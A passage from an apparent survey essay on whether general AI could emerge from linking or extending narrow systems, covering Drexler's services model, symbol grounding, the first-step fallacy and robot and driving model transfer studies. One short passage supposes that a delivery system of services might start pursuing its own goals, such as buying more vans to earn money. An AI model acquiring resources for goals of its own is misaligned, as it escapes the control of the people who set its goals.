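People often confuse the claim that a collection of narrow systems can do any task with the claim that it is an agent with goals of its own. The tradespeople of a large city can do almost any job between them, but they have no goals as a group. A construction firm employs some of the same people and does have goals, such as winning contracts and staying in business.

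Drexler accepts that a collection of services could do any task, and he considers a broad, well-connected set that can keep expanding itself to be general artificial intelligence already. But he denies that it must be a single agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of separate systems into one overall goal, and some systems may be designed to oppose each other, as when one proposes a flight plan and another looks for faults in it. A client can also consult one system without the other, which would make no sense if the two were one agent. Finally, some services are fixed functions, such as a translation program, which cannot negotiate with other systems or adjust its behaviour to suit their purposes.

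None of this rules out an agent with goals of its own. Drexler says that people could use the services to build one, and that services working together might accidentally start to behave like one. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he calls for more research on how to avoid unintended agent-like behaviour. In a separate argument about incentives, he doubts that such an agent would be worth building.

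Tomašev and colleagues are more inclined to expect group agency. They compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can have beliefs and motives that differ from those of their members. They also describe a looser arrangement in which agents trade with each other and prices coordinate their work, much as in a financial market. The market as a whole could then achieve things that no participant could, without having any goal. The term "patchwork AGI" covers both arrangements, so a system described that way may or may not be an agent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss even more powerful collectives, but these develop from systems that are already general, so the discussion doesn't show whether narrow systems would be enough.

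A general agent doesn't need goals of its own. If the clinic sets the goal, and the collection of systems works out the steps and changes them when fog closes the airfield, the collection is already doing much of what a general agent does. If it started buying more vans so that it could make more deliveries and earn more money, it would be pursuing a goal of its own. Drexler's arguments are mostly about that kind of behaviour, so even if they are right, joined services could still amount to a general agent that takes its goals from people.

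### Harnad's objection

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad questioned whether separately built parts would fit together at all. His argument starts from what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a dictionary written only in Chinese finds more Chinese words, and looking those up leads to still more. A program that handles symbols purely by rules has the same problem, because its symbols are connected to each other but not to anything in the world. They have meaning only for the people who read them.

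Harnad's solution was to start with the senses. A neural network learns from examples which features distinguish horses from other animals, and the system attaches the name "horse" to those features. It learns "stripes" in the same way. It can then combine the two names into "zebra", meaning a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. The new symbol has a meaning because its parts are tied to things the system can detect. Harnad concluded that the hope of top-down and bottom-up AI meeting in the middle was "hopelessly modular". He thought the only workable route was from the senses upwards, and that it would never lead to a separate layer of pure symbols like the one top-down researchers had built.

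In the island delivery, for example, an orchestrator might tell the van to wait in the loading bay behind the warehouse. The van's network detects occupied space, lanes and other vehicles, but it may have nothing that corresponds to a loading bay. Engineers could write a special rule for loading bays, and then another for the next unfamiliar phrase. Kirsh expected much the same labour from adding a new layer to a robot for every object.

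Some later writers think the objection is narrower than it looks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, and that his own solution was a hybrid of symbols and neural networks. He accepted systems with different kinds of parts, as long as the symbols grew out of the sensory part. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, goes further and calls the problem ill-posed, because it arises only when designers begin with a ready-made system of symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is closer to Harnad. It accepts that machines should ground their words but finds it unclear how. It also points out that people work from perception to concepts and from expectations to perception. A child learns "red" and "green" from coloured things and then forms the idea of colour, but a listener also predicts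 what kind of word will come next before hearing it.

Training the parts together is probably the best answer to Harnad's objection. Drexler describes systems that learn to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors, so that one can be used to find the other. An orchestrator and a driving network could learn from shared examples what a loading bay looks like. But this concedes much of Harnad's point, because parts that have to learn together aren't independent modules that can just be plugged in. A company adding an existing driving system to its collection might have to retrain it first.

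Some connections need very little shared meaning. An aircraft autopilot accepts a heading in degrees and an altitude in feet, and engineers have long agreed on what those numbers mean, so an orchestrator could use it now without any joint training. Such connections work well for requests the engineers expected, but they become a problem when a new goal depends on something the numbers can't express.

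### When somebody needs to talk to it

In an exchange on the internet forum LessWrong, when driverless cars were still rare, one commenter thought that general AI was more likely to come from expanding a working driverless car than from an academic project, since evolution seemed to have produced general intelligence by stacking one narrow ability on another. A critic raised a more practical objection, that a narrow design eventually meets problems it can't solve. The answer was that engineers can then add a module for the new problem and a supervisor to arbitrate between the modules.

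Critics replied that this produces separate modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, which works well until somebody needs to talk to the machine. Engineers then have to build a complete conversation module, and having a self-driving car doesn't make that easier. Defenders pointed out that human brains evolved this way, from a fish brain with modules added haphazardly. The critics answered that evolution doesn't work like an engineer and had millions of years. The defenders granted this but saw no evidence that general intelligence is anything more than a large collection of specialised modules.

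Kilov (2026) makes a fuller case for that last claim. *Emergence is Overrated* suggests that artificial general intelligence might be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and only weak links between them. Kilov is answering Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that a collection of specialised skills isn't intelligence. For them, intelligence means using a few ideas to solve many problems, as physicists use the inverse square law for both gravity and electric charge.

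Kilov responds that people seldom think like this. In one experiment he cites, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the tissue around it. The same approach works, with several weak rays aimed from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when the story was part of a memory exercise. Expertise is narrow too. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less easily than novices. Kilov argues that if people are generally intelligent despite this, a collection of narrow systems could be as well.

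This is a good reply to anyone who says that such a collection wouldn't be truly intelligent. It is a weaker reply to the critics on LessWrong, who asked how the missing module would be built. A radiologist who can't find Waldo can still hold a conversation, drive home and learn bridge, because one person learned all those skills and can learn more. The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. The parts of a brain evolved together in working animals, so each new part had to fit the others from the start, whereas a van and an autopilot from different manufacturers were developed separately.

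Engineers have since built the conversation module, the large language model, and can connect it to a car. As the critics expected, it didn't develop from driving systems. It also does much more than converse. In the financial report, Agent A has to interpret the request, work out what a good report needs and write the summary. In the island delivery, the orchestrator has to infer that a scanner part may be fragile and that someone should be at the airfield to receive it. Tomašev and colleagues even allow for the members of a patchwork to be copies of a single model. Agents B, C and D could then be the same broad model with different tools, and their success would be little evidence that systems as narrow as an autopilot can be joined into a general one.

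Drexler would answer that coordination is a specialised skill like any other. The manager of a chemical plant doesn't need to know as much chemistry as the chemists or as much accounting as the accountants. That seems right when somebody has already worked out how to divide the job, but with a new kind of job the orchestrator has to work out the division itself, and neither a van nor an autopilot can help with that.

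## The view that general ability comes from elsewhere

Some researchers think that general ability won't come from driving or flying software, whether engineers extend it or combine it with other systems. They disagree about what does lead to general ability. Sceptics about AI progress hold that success on a narrow task isn't partial progress towards general intelligence, and they leave open whether anything else is. Many people who build large AI models think general ability comes from training on very broad data, mostly text and images. Engineers can then give a car or robot general ability by teaching an already broad model to steer or grasp.

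### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it widely known. Dreyfus criticised the belief that AI researchers had been moving along a continuum towards true AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to treating a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards a moon landing.

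*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes both brothers and lists this fallacy first of four that make people overconfident about AI. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the missing ingredient is common sense. By this she means infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people, together with the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies with past experience.

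Applied to driving aids, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A driving system has become much better at driving.
2. That is progress towards general intelligence only if the methods behind it, taken further, would also produce the other abilities that general intelligence needs.
3. General intelligence needs common sense.
4. A system can become much better at driving through methods that would never produce common sense.
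5. Therefore, the improvement in driving doesn't by itself show that anyone is closer to general intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is plainly true for aircraft autopilots. A more accurate pressure sensor improves altitude hold, and nobody expects common sense to come from that. The premise is less certain for a driving network, which has to deal with people and animals. Anyone who thinks driving is "AI-complete" will say that at some point driving can't improve further without common sense.

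The conclusion is only that we can't infer progress towards general intelligence from better driving alone. Better driving could still be progress. The stronger claim, that it isn't, looks obvious in the monkey analogy only because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody has a comparable measure of the distance between driving and general intelligence, so the analogy assumes what the sceptic is supposed to prove.

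An experiment could refute the stronger claim. Suppose engineers trained several networks only on driving, to different levels of skill, and then gave each the same small amount of practice at an unrelated job such as emptying a dishwasher. If the networks that drove better consistently learned the new job faster, driving skill would be measurable partial progress toward general ability. Researchers who train one model on many kinds of robot have begun to collect related evidence. The fourth premise would be doubtful if every network that drove above a certain standard also reasoned well about everyday matters unrelated to roads.

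Sceptics have done worse when they named specific tasks that machines couldn't do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the suggestion that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. The five-step argument includes no such prediction, which protects it from being proved wrong in this way but also means that no single impressive machine can count against it.

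GPT-3 fits Mitchell's argument less well than the other examples do, because it was a step towards more general systems. Later language models used much the same method, with more computing power and further training, and they can do far more. But GPT-3 was never narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. It could already attempt translations, summaries and simple programs, because its training text contained examples of all of them. The case therefore doesn't undermine the argument about narrow systems, and it gives some support to people who think that breadth of training is what matters.

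### Broad first, independent later

The best-known defence of large-scale training is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case the quickest way to improve a system is to build their own knowledge into it. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, and over a slightly longer period than a typical project, methods that can use the extra power overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. Michael Nielsen, who commented on the essay as a self-described outsider, identifies search and learning as the two methods that keep outperforming the others.

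The bitter lesson doesn't favour language models over driving networks, although people often cite it in support of language models. Elluswamy's reason for training a single network at Tesla is close to Sutton's argument: engineers can't write down all the judgements driving involves. The lesson does count against autopilot modes and Brooks's layers, which engineers design by hand. Sutton's essay supports training on broad data only if a learning system can become no broader than what it learns from. This is hard to deny for factual knowledge, since a network trained only on road video would never come across tax law, even with unlimited computing power. It is less obvious for reasoning, because a skill learned on one subject might work on others.

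The history of language models fits the claim. Engineers trained them to predict the next token in text from a very wide range of sources, and the models became able to attempt many kinds of written task. At first they only answered prompts. Developers later gave them tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, and the models took on longer tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the later of their two language systems higher only on autonomy, which matches part of this sequence. Driving systems, by contrast, gained a great deal of autonomy but still only drive.

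By late 2026, agents built on language models could write and run software, search for information and work through long tasks with little help. For example, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, a study of driving and robot models, that they used language-model assistants to write, debug and run evaluation software, discuss the design of experiments, check proofs, search the literature and draft text. The researchers reviewed all of this work, and a person did the rating when a safety driver had to take over from a driving model. No driving system could have done any of the assistants' jobs, though it is a separate question whether such assistants could drive.

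### From words to movements

Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. A car or robot instead needs numbers in a fixed format, many times a minute. Engineers have two main ways to get these numbers from the model.

One is to treat movements as another kind of text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, did this at Google DeepMind with a robot arm on wheels. They described each action with eight numbers. Three specify how far the gripper should move, three how it should rotate and one how far it should open, and the last signals that the task is finished. The seven continuous quantities each have 256 possible values, which amounts to

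b = round(255 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min))

where a is the desired movement, a_min and a_max are the ends of its range, and b is a whole number from 0 to 255. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one action, each value would cover about 0.8 millimetres. One of the two vision-language models that the team used already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they reused those. In the other, they gave new meanings to the 256 tokens it used least.

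The team then trained the model on demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "open drawer". The aim of training is the same as for ordinary text, to make the correct next token as probable as possible:

L = −Σₖ log p(bₖ | b₁, …, bₖ₋₁, image, instruction)

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and bₖ is the k-th number in the demonstrated action. If the model were trained only on robot data at this stage, it might lose much of what it had learned earlier. Brohan and colleagues therefore mixed in the original web data, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot demonstrations made up between half and two-thirds of the mixture.

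The other way is to add a separate action module. Producing a long movement one token at a time is slow, and rounding loses precision. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps the vision-language model for interpreting the scene and attaches a second network that generates a whole series of movements together. It uses a technique called flow matching, which starts with random numbers in place of the movements and adjusts them in small steps:

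A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), τ, h)

A is the full series of movements, τ runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the step size. The added network v computes the direction of each adjustment from h, the vision-language model's internal representation of the images and instruction. Engineers train v by blending a demonstrated series with random noise and having v predict the direction from the noise towards the demonstration. With a step size of 0.1, the module needs ten steps, regardless of how many movements are in the series.

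Driving models usually output a path instead of direct commands to the steering and brakes. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a research project at Waymo, adapted Google's Gemini for this. The model receives camera images, the car's recent positions and a navigation instruction such as "turn left". It writes the car's future positions as ordinary decimal numbers, and other software turns them into acceleration and steering. Hwang and colleagues chose plain text over special tokens so that the model could reuse as much of its earlier training as possible. The only labels it needed for this task were the car's actual future positions, which any recording of human driving contains.

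### How much the broad training helps

RT-2 provides the clearest evidence that broad training helps a robot. Its robot data came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with several other systems in about 6,000 trials. One was RT-1, an earlier and much smaller model that learned from the same robot data but wasn't built on a pretrained vision-language model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

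| Model | Familiar tasks | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | Instructions needing outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (35 million parameters) | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| RT-2 (12 billion) | 93 | 62 | 40 |
| RT-2 (55 billion) | 91 | 62 | 60 |

The models did equally well on tasks like those in the robot data but differed when something was new. The instructions in the last column, which nothing in the robot data covered, included moving a banana to the sum of two plus one and moving a can to the person with glasses.

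Size alone can't explain the gain. When Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on the robot data, it succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. The same network reached 42 per cent when it was trained on web data first, and 44 per cent when the team also kept web data in the mixture during robot training. Keeping the web data helped the largest model more, raising its rate from 52 to 63 per cent.

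With extra training to write a short plan before acting, RT-2 could also choose a rock as an improvised hammer. Two years earlier, Mitchell had written that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Choosing the rock shows a small piece of common sense, which RT-2 learned from web data.

However, the broad training didn't give the robot any new movements. RT-2 was poor at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In one test it correctly found a pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table. Web data helped it choose what to do with skills it had already learned from demonstrations. That made it more general, but it still needed other data to learn new movements.

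EMMA's gain from broad training was smaller and harder to interpret. On nuScenes, a public driving benchmark, a model uses two seconds of history to predict the car's path for the next three. EMMA's average error was 0.37 metres when it started from random values, 0.32 when it started from Gemini, and 0.29 after further training on Waymo's own driving data. But a simple network that received the car's recent motion and no camera images scored 0.35, so the benchmark is a weak test of common sense. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that many of its scenes can be solved by extending the car's past path.

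Newer models may have a similar problem. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines driving models that generate images of possible futures before they choose a path. Removing the image cues made existing models plan only slightly worse, so they apparently made little use of what the cameras recorded. Mitchell describes such cases as shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues responded by making their own model represent each nearby road user separately, with its position and motion.

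A longer test on Waymo's data is more informative about where EMMA's ability came from. It measured the error five seconds ahead.

| Model | Error at five seconds (metres) |
|---|---|
| Wayformer, a specialised prediction model | 0.63 |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.68 |
| EMMA, with additional training on Waymo's driving data | 0.61 |
| EMMA, with that training and written reasoning | 0.54 |

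Wayformer had richer inputs, including information from lidar (which measures distance with lasers), so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Still, EMMA outperformed it only after training on about 200,000 hours of driving, and its performance hadn't stopped improving when the data ran out. The written reasoning helped too, and most of that benefit probably came from training on explanations. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when the model wrote the path first and the reasoning afterwards, and reasoning that comes second can't influence the path.

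### Slow thinkers at the wheel

EMMA was a research model that used at most four camera frames and couldn't take in lidar or radar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that gives a model of this kind a smaller role. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar readings and tracks the objects around the car. A vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the fast component might find nothing in the way, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

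These models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation. Separate software then checks each proposed path before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models reason well about a scene, but they are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space on their own. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave another reason for this setup in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Even the best models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate", and a car can't start over after a mistake.

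Waymo has only partly followed the bitter lesson. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, but it keeps detailed maps and explicit lists of objects, partly because they make the system's output easier to check. Engineers also adapt the Gemini-trained component to driving. This helps the taxi cope with burning vehicles, but it doesn't put a general agent in the car.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models give the broad model a larger part in the driving. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the team trained the company's Cosmos-Reason model further on driving data, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Annotators and automated tools labelled the data with reasoning, and the team tested the resulting model in a vehicle. Its successors are demanding to run. Huang and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, took nearly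 a second to produce each plan on a workstation graphics card. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 29 metres in that time. The researchers couldn't run Alpamayo 2 Super on their test system because it needs six cameras and 70 gigabytes of memory.

In timing tests, other broad models took between half a second and four seconds to produce each plan, while older driving networks took less than a tenth of a second. The old doubt about computers and ping-pong now applies to the model, which may be too slow to decide where to move the arm even though the arm itself is now fast enough.

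The harm from a delay depends on what the car does in the meantime. It can often keep driving with an old camera image, but repeating an old steering command soon takes it off its path. Huang and colleagues tested a driving model called SimLingo in simulation. When they made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan took longer than half a second, it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. When they instead froze the camera image for up to three seconds but let the model keep replanning with up-to-date speed and position, collisions stayed close to the normal rate.

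They also tested models on a full-sized car, at low speed and with a safety driver, over a 143-metre route with one right turn. The scores in this table are out of 100 on a standard driving benchmark.

| Model | Type | Benchmark score | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | World model | 91.2 | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | Vision-language-action model | 90.4 | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | World model | 90.3 | 4 of 5 |
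| LTF | Older driving network | 84.1 | 5 of 5 |

Slow planning doesn't fully explain the failures. DriveVA exceeded the 1.2-second time limit on every plan, but ReCogDrive missed it by only 4 milliseconds, too little to account for five failures. LTF still finished every trip when the researchers delayed its plans by an extra second. This was a small study with one car, so it can't rank the models in general, but it shows that a broader model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily drive better. The contrast with the research team's assistants is striking, though the driving models are probably far smaller.

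### Where the routes may meet

People who want to extend driving systems have a good reply, which is that vehicle fleets can supply what models trained on text and images lack. Such a model may recognise a fire, but it has little experience of moving through traffic, reacts slowly and makes too many mistakes. EMMA overtook its specialised rival only with fleet data. Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match the scale of web data in the near future, but cars are one of the few machines that already collect physical data in huge amounts.

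Waymo supports part of this reply. It says nothing can replace miles driven without a human in the car, because a person at the wheel deals with situations that the system would otherwise have to handle. But Waymo also calls the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". On this view, Tesla's approach commits a version of the first-step fallacy within driving itself. Waymo competes with Tesla and so has a commercial interest in making this argument, but its cars have also driven more than 200 million miles without a driver.

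The reply shows that broad training isn't enough to make a good driver, but not that driving can make a system general. If one machine combines the two routes, the fleet will have contributed physical skill, while the ability to understand new instructions and plan unfamiliar jobs will have come mostly from text and images. A supporter of extension could answer that physical skill is part of generality, and that an agent confined to a computer is incomplete. The disagreement is partly about how to define generality.

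Aircraft are the clearer case. An autopilot would work well with a slow model, because it can keep measuring and holding the current altitude and heading while the model spends several seconds choosing new ones. Its loops would provide fast, reliable control, but a conventional autopilot has learned nothing it could pass on, so all the general ability in such an aircraft would come from the model.

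The question is still open for cars, but experiments could test it. Brohan and colleagues removed the web training and measured how much worse the robot became. The reverse test would add a fleet's driving data to a broad model and measure whether the model improved at anything other than driving. Hwang and colleagues tested EMMA only on driving tasks. Combining three of these tasks improved object detection by 5.5 per cent and lane mapping by 2.4 per cent, but did not clearly improve planning of the car's path.

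## Whether skill in one domain carries over to another

Transfer is the effect of training on one task or embodiment (the particular body a system controls, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm) on performance in another. The view that a driving system can be extended until it is general depends on transfer being large. If learning to drive helps a system learn warehouse work faster, and both help it learn cooking faster, each new skill takes less data than the one before, and a company with millions of cars has a head start on other tasks. Without transfer, each new job takes as much data as if the company had no driving data, and the company ends up with a set of separate skills instead of a general system.

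### How to measure transfer

Suppose engineers want to know whether driving data helps with household work. They train one copy of a model on household data alone. They train a second copy, of the same size and with the same computing budget, on household and driving data together. Then they score both copies on household tasks:

transfer = S(household + driving) − S(household)

Here S is the score on household tasks. A positive result means that the driving data helped. Researchers call a negative result negative transfer.

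The comparison is hard to interpret because adding driving data means either cutting household data or training for longer. If both copies see a million examples, the second gets less household practice, which might explain a lower score, but a higher score would be strong evidence of transfer. If the second copy instead sees all the household data and then the driving data as well, the extra training might explain a higher score, but a lower score would be strong evidence that the driving data did harm.

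*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network that used a single set of learned weights for 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Gato showed that very different skills can fit in one network, but that alone does not show that learning one skill improves another.

### Arms, wheels and a drone

*Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (2024), by Doshi, Walke and colleagues, came closer to testing transfer. It presented CrossFormer, a single policy (a network that chooses actions) trained on about 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot. CrossFormer controlled arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and a quadcopter. It matched specialist policies built for single robots but didn't clearly beat them, and the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't found significant positive transfer. Matching the specialists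 is useful to a company that would rather maintain one network than twenty, but the extension view also expects experience with one body to make the next one easier to control.

Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, did find a gain, and their data included cars. They gave every robot its goal as a picture, and the robot had to move until its own camera saw roughly the same thing. They expected transfer because when a camera moves left, the scene shifts in the same way whether the camera is on a car or on the wrist of a robot arm. They rewrote the recorded actions so that the directions agreed. Because the arm's camera pointed down at a table, "forward" for a vehicle became "down" for the arm.

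They then trained policies on different mixtures of data and tested each on five robot-arm tasks, such as taking an object from a shelf. The arm attempted each task 20 times. The table gives the average over all five tasks.

| Training data | Success with the arm (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Robot arms only | 51 |
| Arms and mobile robots | 64 |
| Arms, mobile robots and cars | 71 |
| Arms, cars and another dataset (M3ED), without the main mobile-robot data | 50 |

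With 100 attempts per mixture, the rise from 51 to 71 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the step from 64 to 71, which came from adding car data, easily could be. In the last row, which leaves out the main collection of mobile-robot recordings, car data left the arm no better than training on arms alone, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to start from driving.

The kind of navigation data mattered a lot. On four of the tasks, policies trained only on data from robot arms succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average. Adding one set of indoor recordings raised this to 64 per cent, while adding recordings from an off-road vehicle on trails lowered it to 11 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the indoor recordings helped because indoor scenes contain sharp angles and objects with clear edges, as tabletop scenes do.

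In a further experiment without goal pictures, where any successful grasp counted, mobile-robot data raised the arm's success on one job only from 40 to 45 per cent. With goal pictures, it raised success at grasping the correct object from 20 to 55 per cent. The arm probably learned little about grasping from this data, but it seems to have learned to compare where it is with where it should be, which a robot also needs to do when driving down a corridor.

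Transfer in the other direction was weaker: arm data improved navigation by 5 to 7 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues say could be variation between runs. They also flew a small drone using a policy trained without any data from that drone, but their figures conflict. The main text reports 95 per cent success both with and without arm data, while the appendix reports 40 per cent with arm and car data and between 65 and 80 per cent without them. The results suggest that a policy trained on ground robots can steer a drone through a simple indoor course, but they don't establish how arm data affects flying.

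### Driving data and household tasks

Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes phones and cars, has compared driving and household work more directly. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) describes how its Embodied Intelligence Team took a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it in four stages. The first stage used household data, and the second used driving data mixed with the earlier data. The third added examples with written reasoning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning. According to the team, the two domains show "strong positive transfer and mutually reinforce one another".

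The team also trained simpler versions for comparison. "Where to act" in this table means pointing to the spot in an image where a robot should grasp, or to a free space where it could put something down. All scores are out of 100.

| Training | Where to act | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Household average | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
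| Household data only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

The third row is the most relevant to the extension view because it covers a broad model that engineers then trained only to understand driving. The model's spatial reasoning and task planning hardly changed, and it became much worse at finding where a robot should act. Household training did not improve driving either.

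A model trained on both driving and household tasks scored 1.8 points higher on household tasks than a model trained only on those tasks. It did so with less household training, because the total amount of training was roughly equal. Most of the gain came from task planning, where it scored about six points higher. On driving, it scored 2.2 points lower than the driving-only model, which may reflect less driving training. The comparison gives only one score per model and no measure of how much scores vary between runs, so differences of two points are weak evidence.

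The main evidence for mutual reinforcement is the last row, where both scores are well above those of any single-domain model. But none of the single-domain models went through the four stages, which include written reasoning and reinforcement learning. Either of these could have raised the scores without any transfer between domains. A fair test would put a driving-only model and a household-only model through the same stages.

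Nearly all of the team's tests also had the model answer questions or mark points. Of the 29 benchmarks, 17 cover household robots and 12 cover driving. The model chooses the next step of a recipe, marks the handle of a spoon, describes a hazard or explains why a car should yield, all without moving a robot. Xiaomi does show pictures of household robots following the model's marked points, but gives no success rates.

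The driving tests come somewhat closer to testing control. On NAVSIM, a public benchmark, *MiMo-Embodied* plans a car's path for the next four seconds from one camera image, and it scored 91.0 after further training. The rival model ReCogDrive scored 90.4, but in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, a ReCogDrive model with that score finished none of its five trips on a real car. On Xiaomi's private driving data, *MiMo-Embodied* predicted human drivers' paths better than an older vision-language model did, especially in turns and lane changes. The older model lacked household data but also differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much that data helped with driving.

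### One teacher for six kinds of body

XPENG covers a wider range of machines than Xiaomi. Its WorldGPT, announced in November 2026, learns from cars, boats, drones, single robot arms, pairs of arms and humanoids. It takes an instruction and about a second of camera images, generates video of the next several seconds, and plans actions to match. Gasgoo's *XPENG's WorldGPT aims to unify six types of embodiments* (2026) explains the company's reasoning. A car's pedals have nothing in common with an arm's joints, but both machines have cameras, so video can serve as a common format. Parking a car, docking a boat and putting a cup in a holder all involve watching a gap and correcting the approach until the gap closes.

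The full model is too large to run in a car or robot, so XPENG keeps it in a data centre and distils it into a smaller model for each kind of body. A new kind of body should then need only a little data of its own.

The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reports in *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026) that WorldGPT took first place on 12 public benchmarks. Four of them test driving, including a Waymo challenge built from 4,021 clips of rare situations. The model succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time on a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. It also came first on a second test of handling objects, LIBERO-Pro 2.0, which disturbs the surroundings and the robot's movements. The remaining benchmarks cover visual understanding and video generation, and none of the 12 tests flying or boating.

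WorldGPT's ranking can't establish 机器之心's conclusion that training on many bodies strengthened each skill and diluted none. Its rivals differ from it in size, data and computing power, any of which could explain a win. Testing the conclusion requires comparing WorldGPT with a model of the same size that XPENG trained only on cars. The results do make severe interference unlikely, since a model that badly confused boats with robot arms probably wouldn't top a driving challenge. This is a stronger version of CrossFormer's result.

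*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), by the company's Auto World Model Team, describes Xiaomi's newest system, a model that generates video of what will happen next on a road or around a robot. Its training data includes 5.4 million driving samples, 3.6 million robot samples and 3.6 million general ones. On a test of generated video, it scored 78.0 for driving scenes and 77.1 for robot scenes, against 77.4 and 77.0 for the next best models. These margins are narrow, and the test again has the problem that it compares whole systems from different developers. The team also finishes training by fine-tuning the model separately for each use, with one set of weights for a car with seven cameras and another for a robot with three. Like XPENG, Xiaomi thus shares knowledge early in training and specialises before use.

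Tesla appears to share less. 机器之心 reports that the version of its driving software released on 21 November 2026 uses the same visual encoder as Tesla's taxis and Optimus robot. An encoder turns images into an internal description that other parts of the network use. Tesla trained this one on millions of internet videos, so some of what its cars and robots now share didn't come from driving.

### How more robots can make a model worse

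Negative transfer has a fairly simple cause in robotics, which is that the same number can mean different things on different machines. Imagine two robot arms that face each other across a table, with a camera behind the first. Each arm records its movements relative to its own base. To push a cup 5 centimetres away from the camera, the first arm has to move forward, which it records as +5. The second has to move backward, which it records as −5. A network that can't tell the arms apart, and that learns by reducing its squared error, faces this loss:

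L(a) = ½(a − 5)² + ½(a + 5)²

The loss is smallest at a = 0, so the network learns to leave the cup where it is. In practice, a network's input usually shows which robot it is controlling. But the network then has to learn a separate rule for each robot, and practice with the first arm helps little with the second.

The remedy is to describe every movement from the camera's point of view:

Δ_camera = R · Δ_base

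Δ_base is the movement as the robot recorded it, and R is the rotation between the robot's base and the camera. Both arms' records of the push are now +5. R is hard to find because most old datasets don't include it. In *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame*, Xie, Meng and colleagues (2025) estimated R from the video, adjusting the estimate until a computer drawing of the robot lined up with the real one. They did this for 16 datasets from four kinds of robot.

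They then compared models pretrained on other robots' data with one that had no such pretraining. They trained every model on the target robot's own data, and the table gives success rates in per cent at the end of that training.

| Pretraining on other robots | Simulated robot | Real robot |
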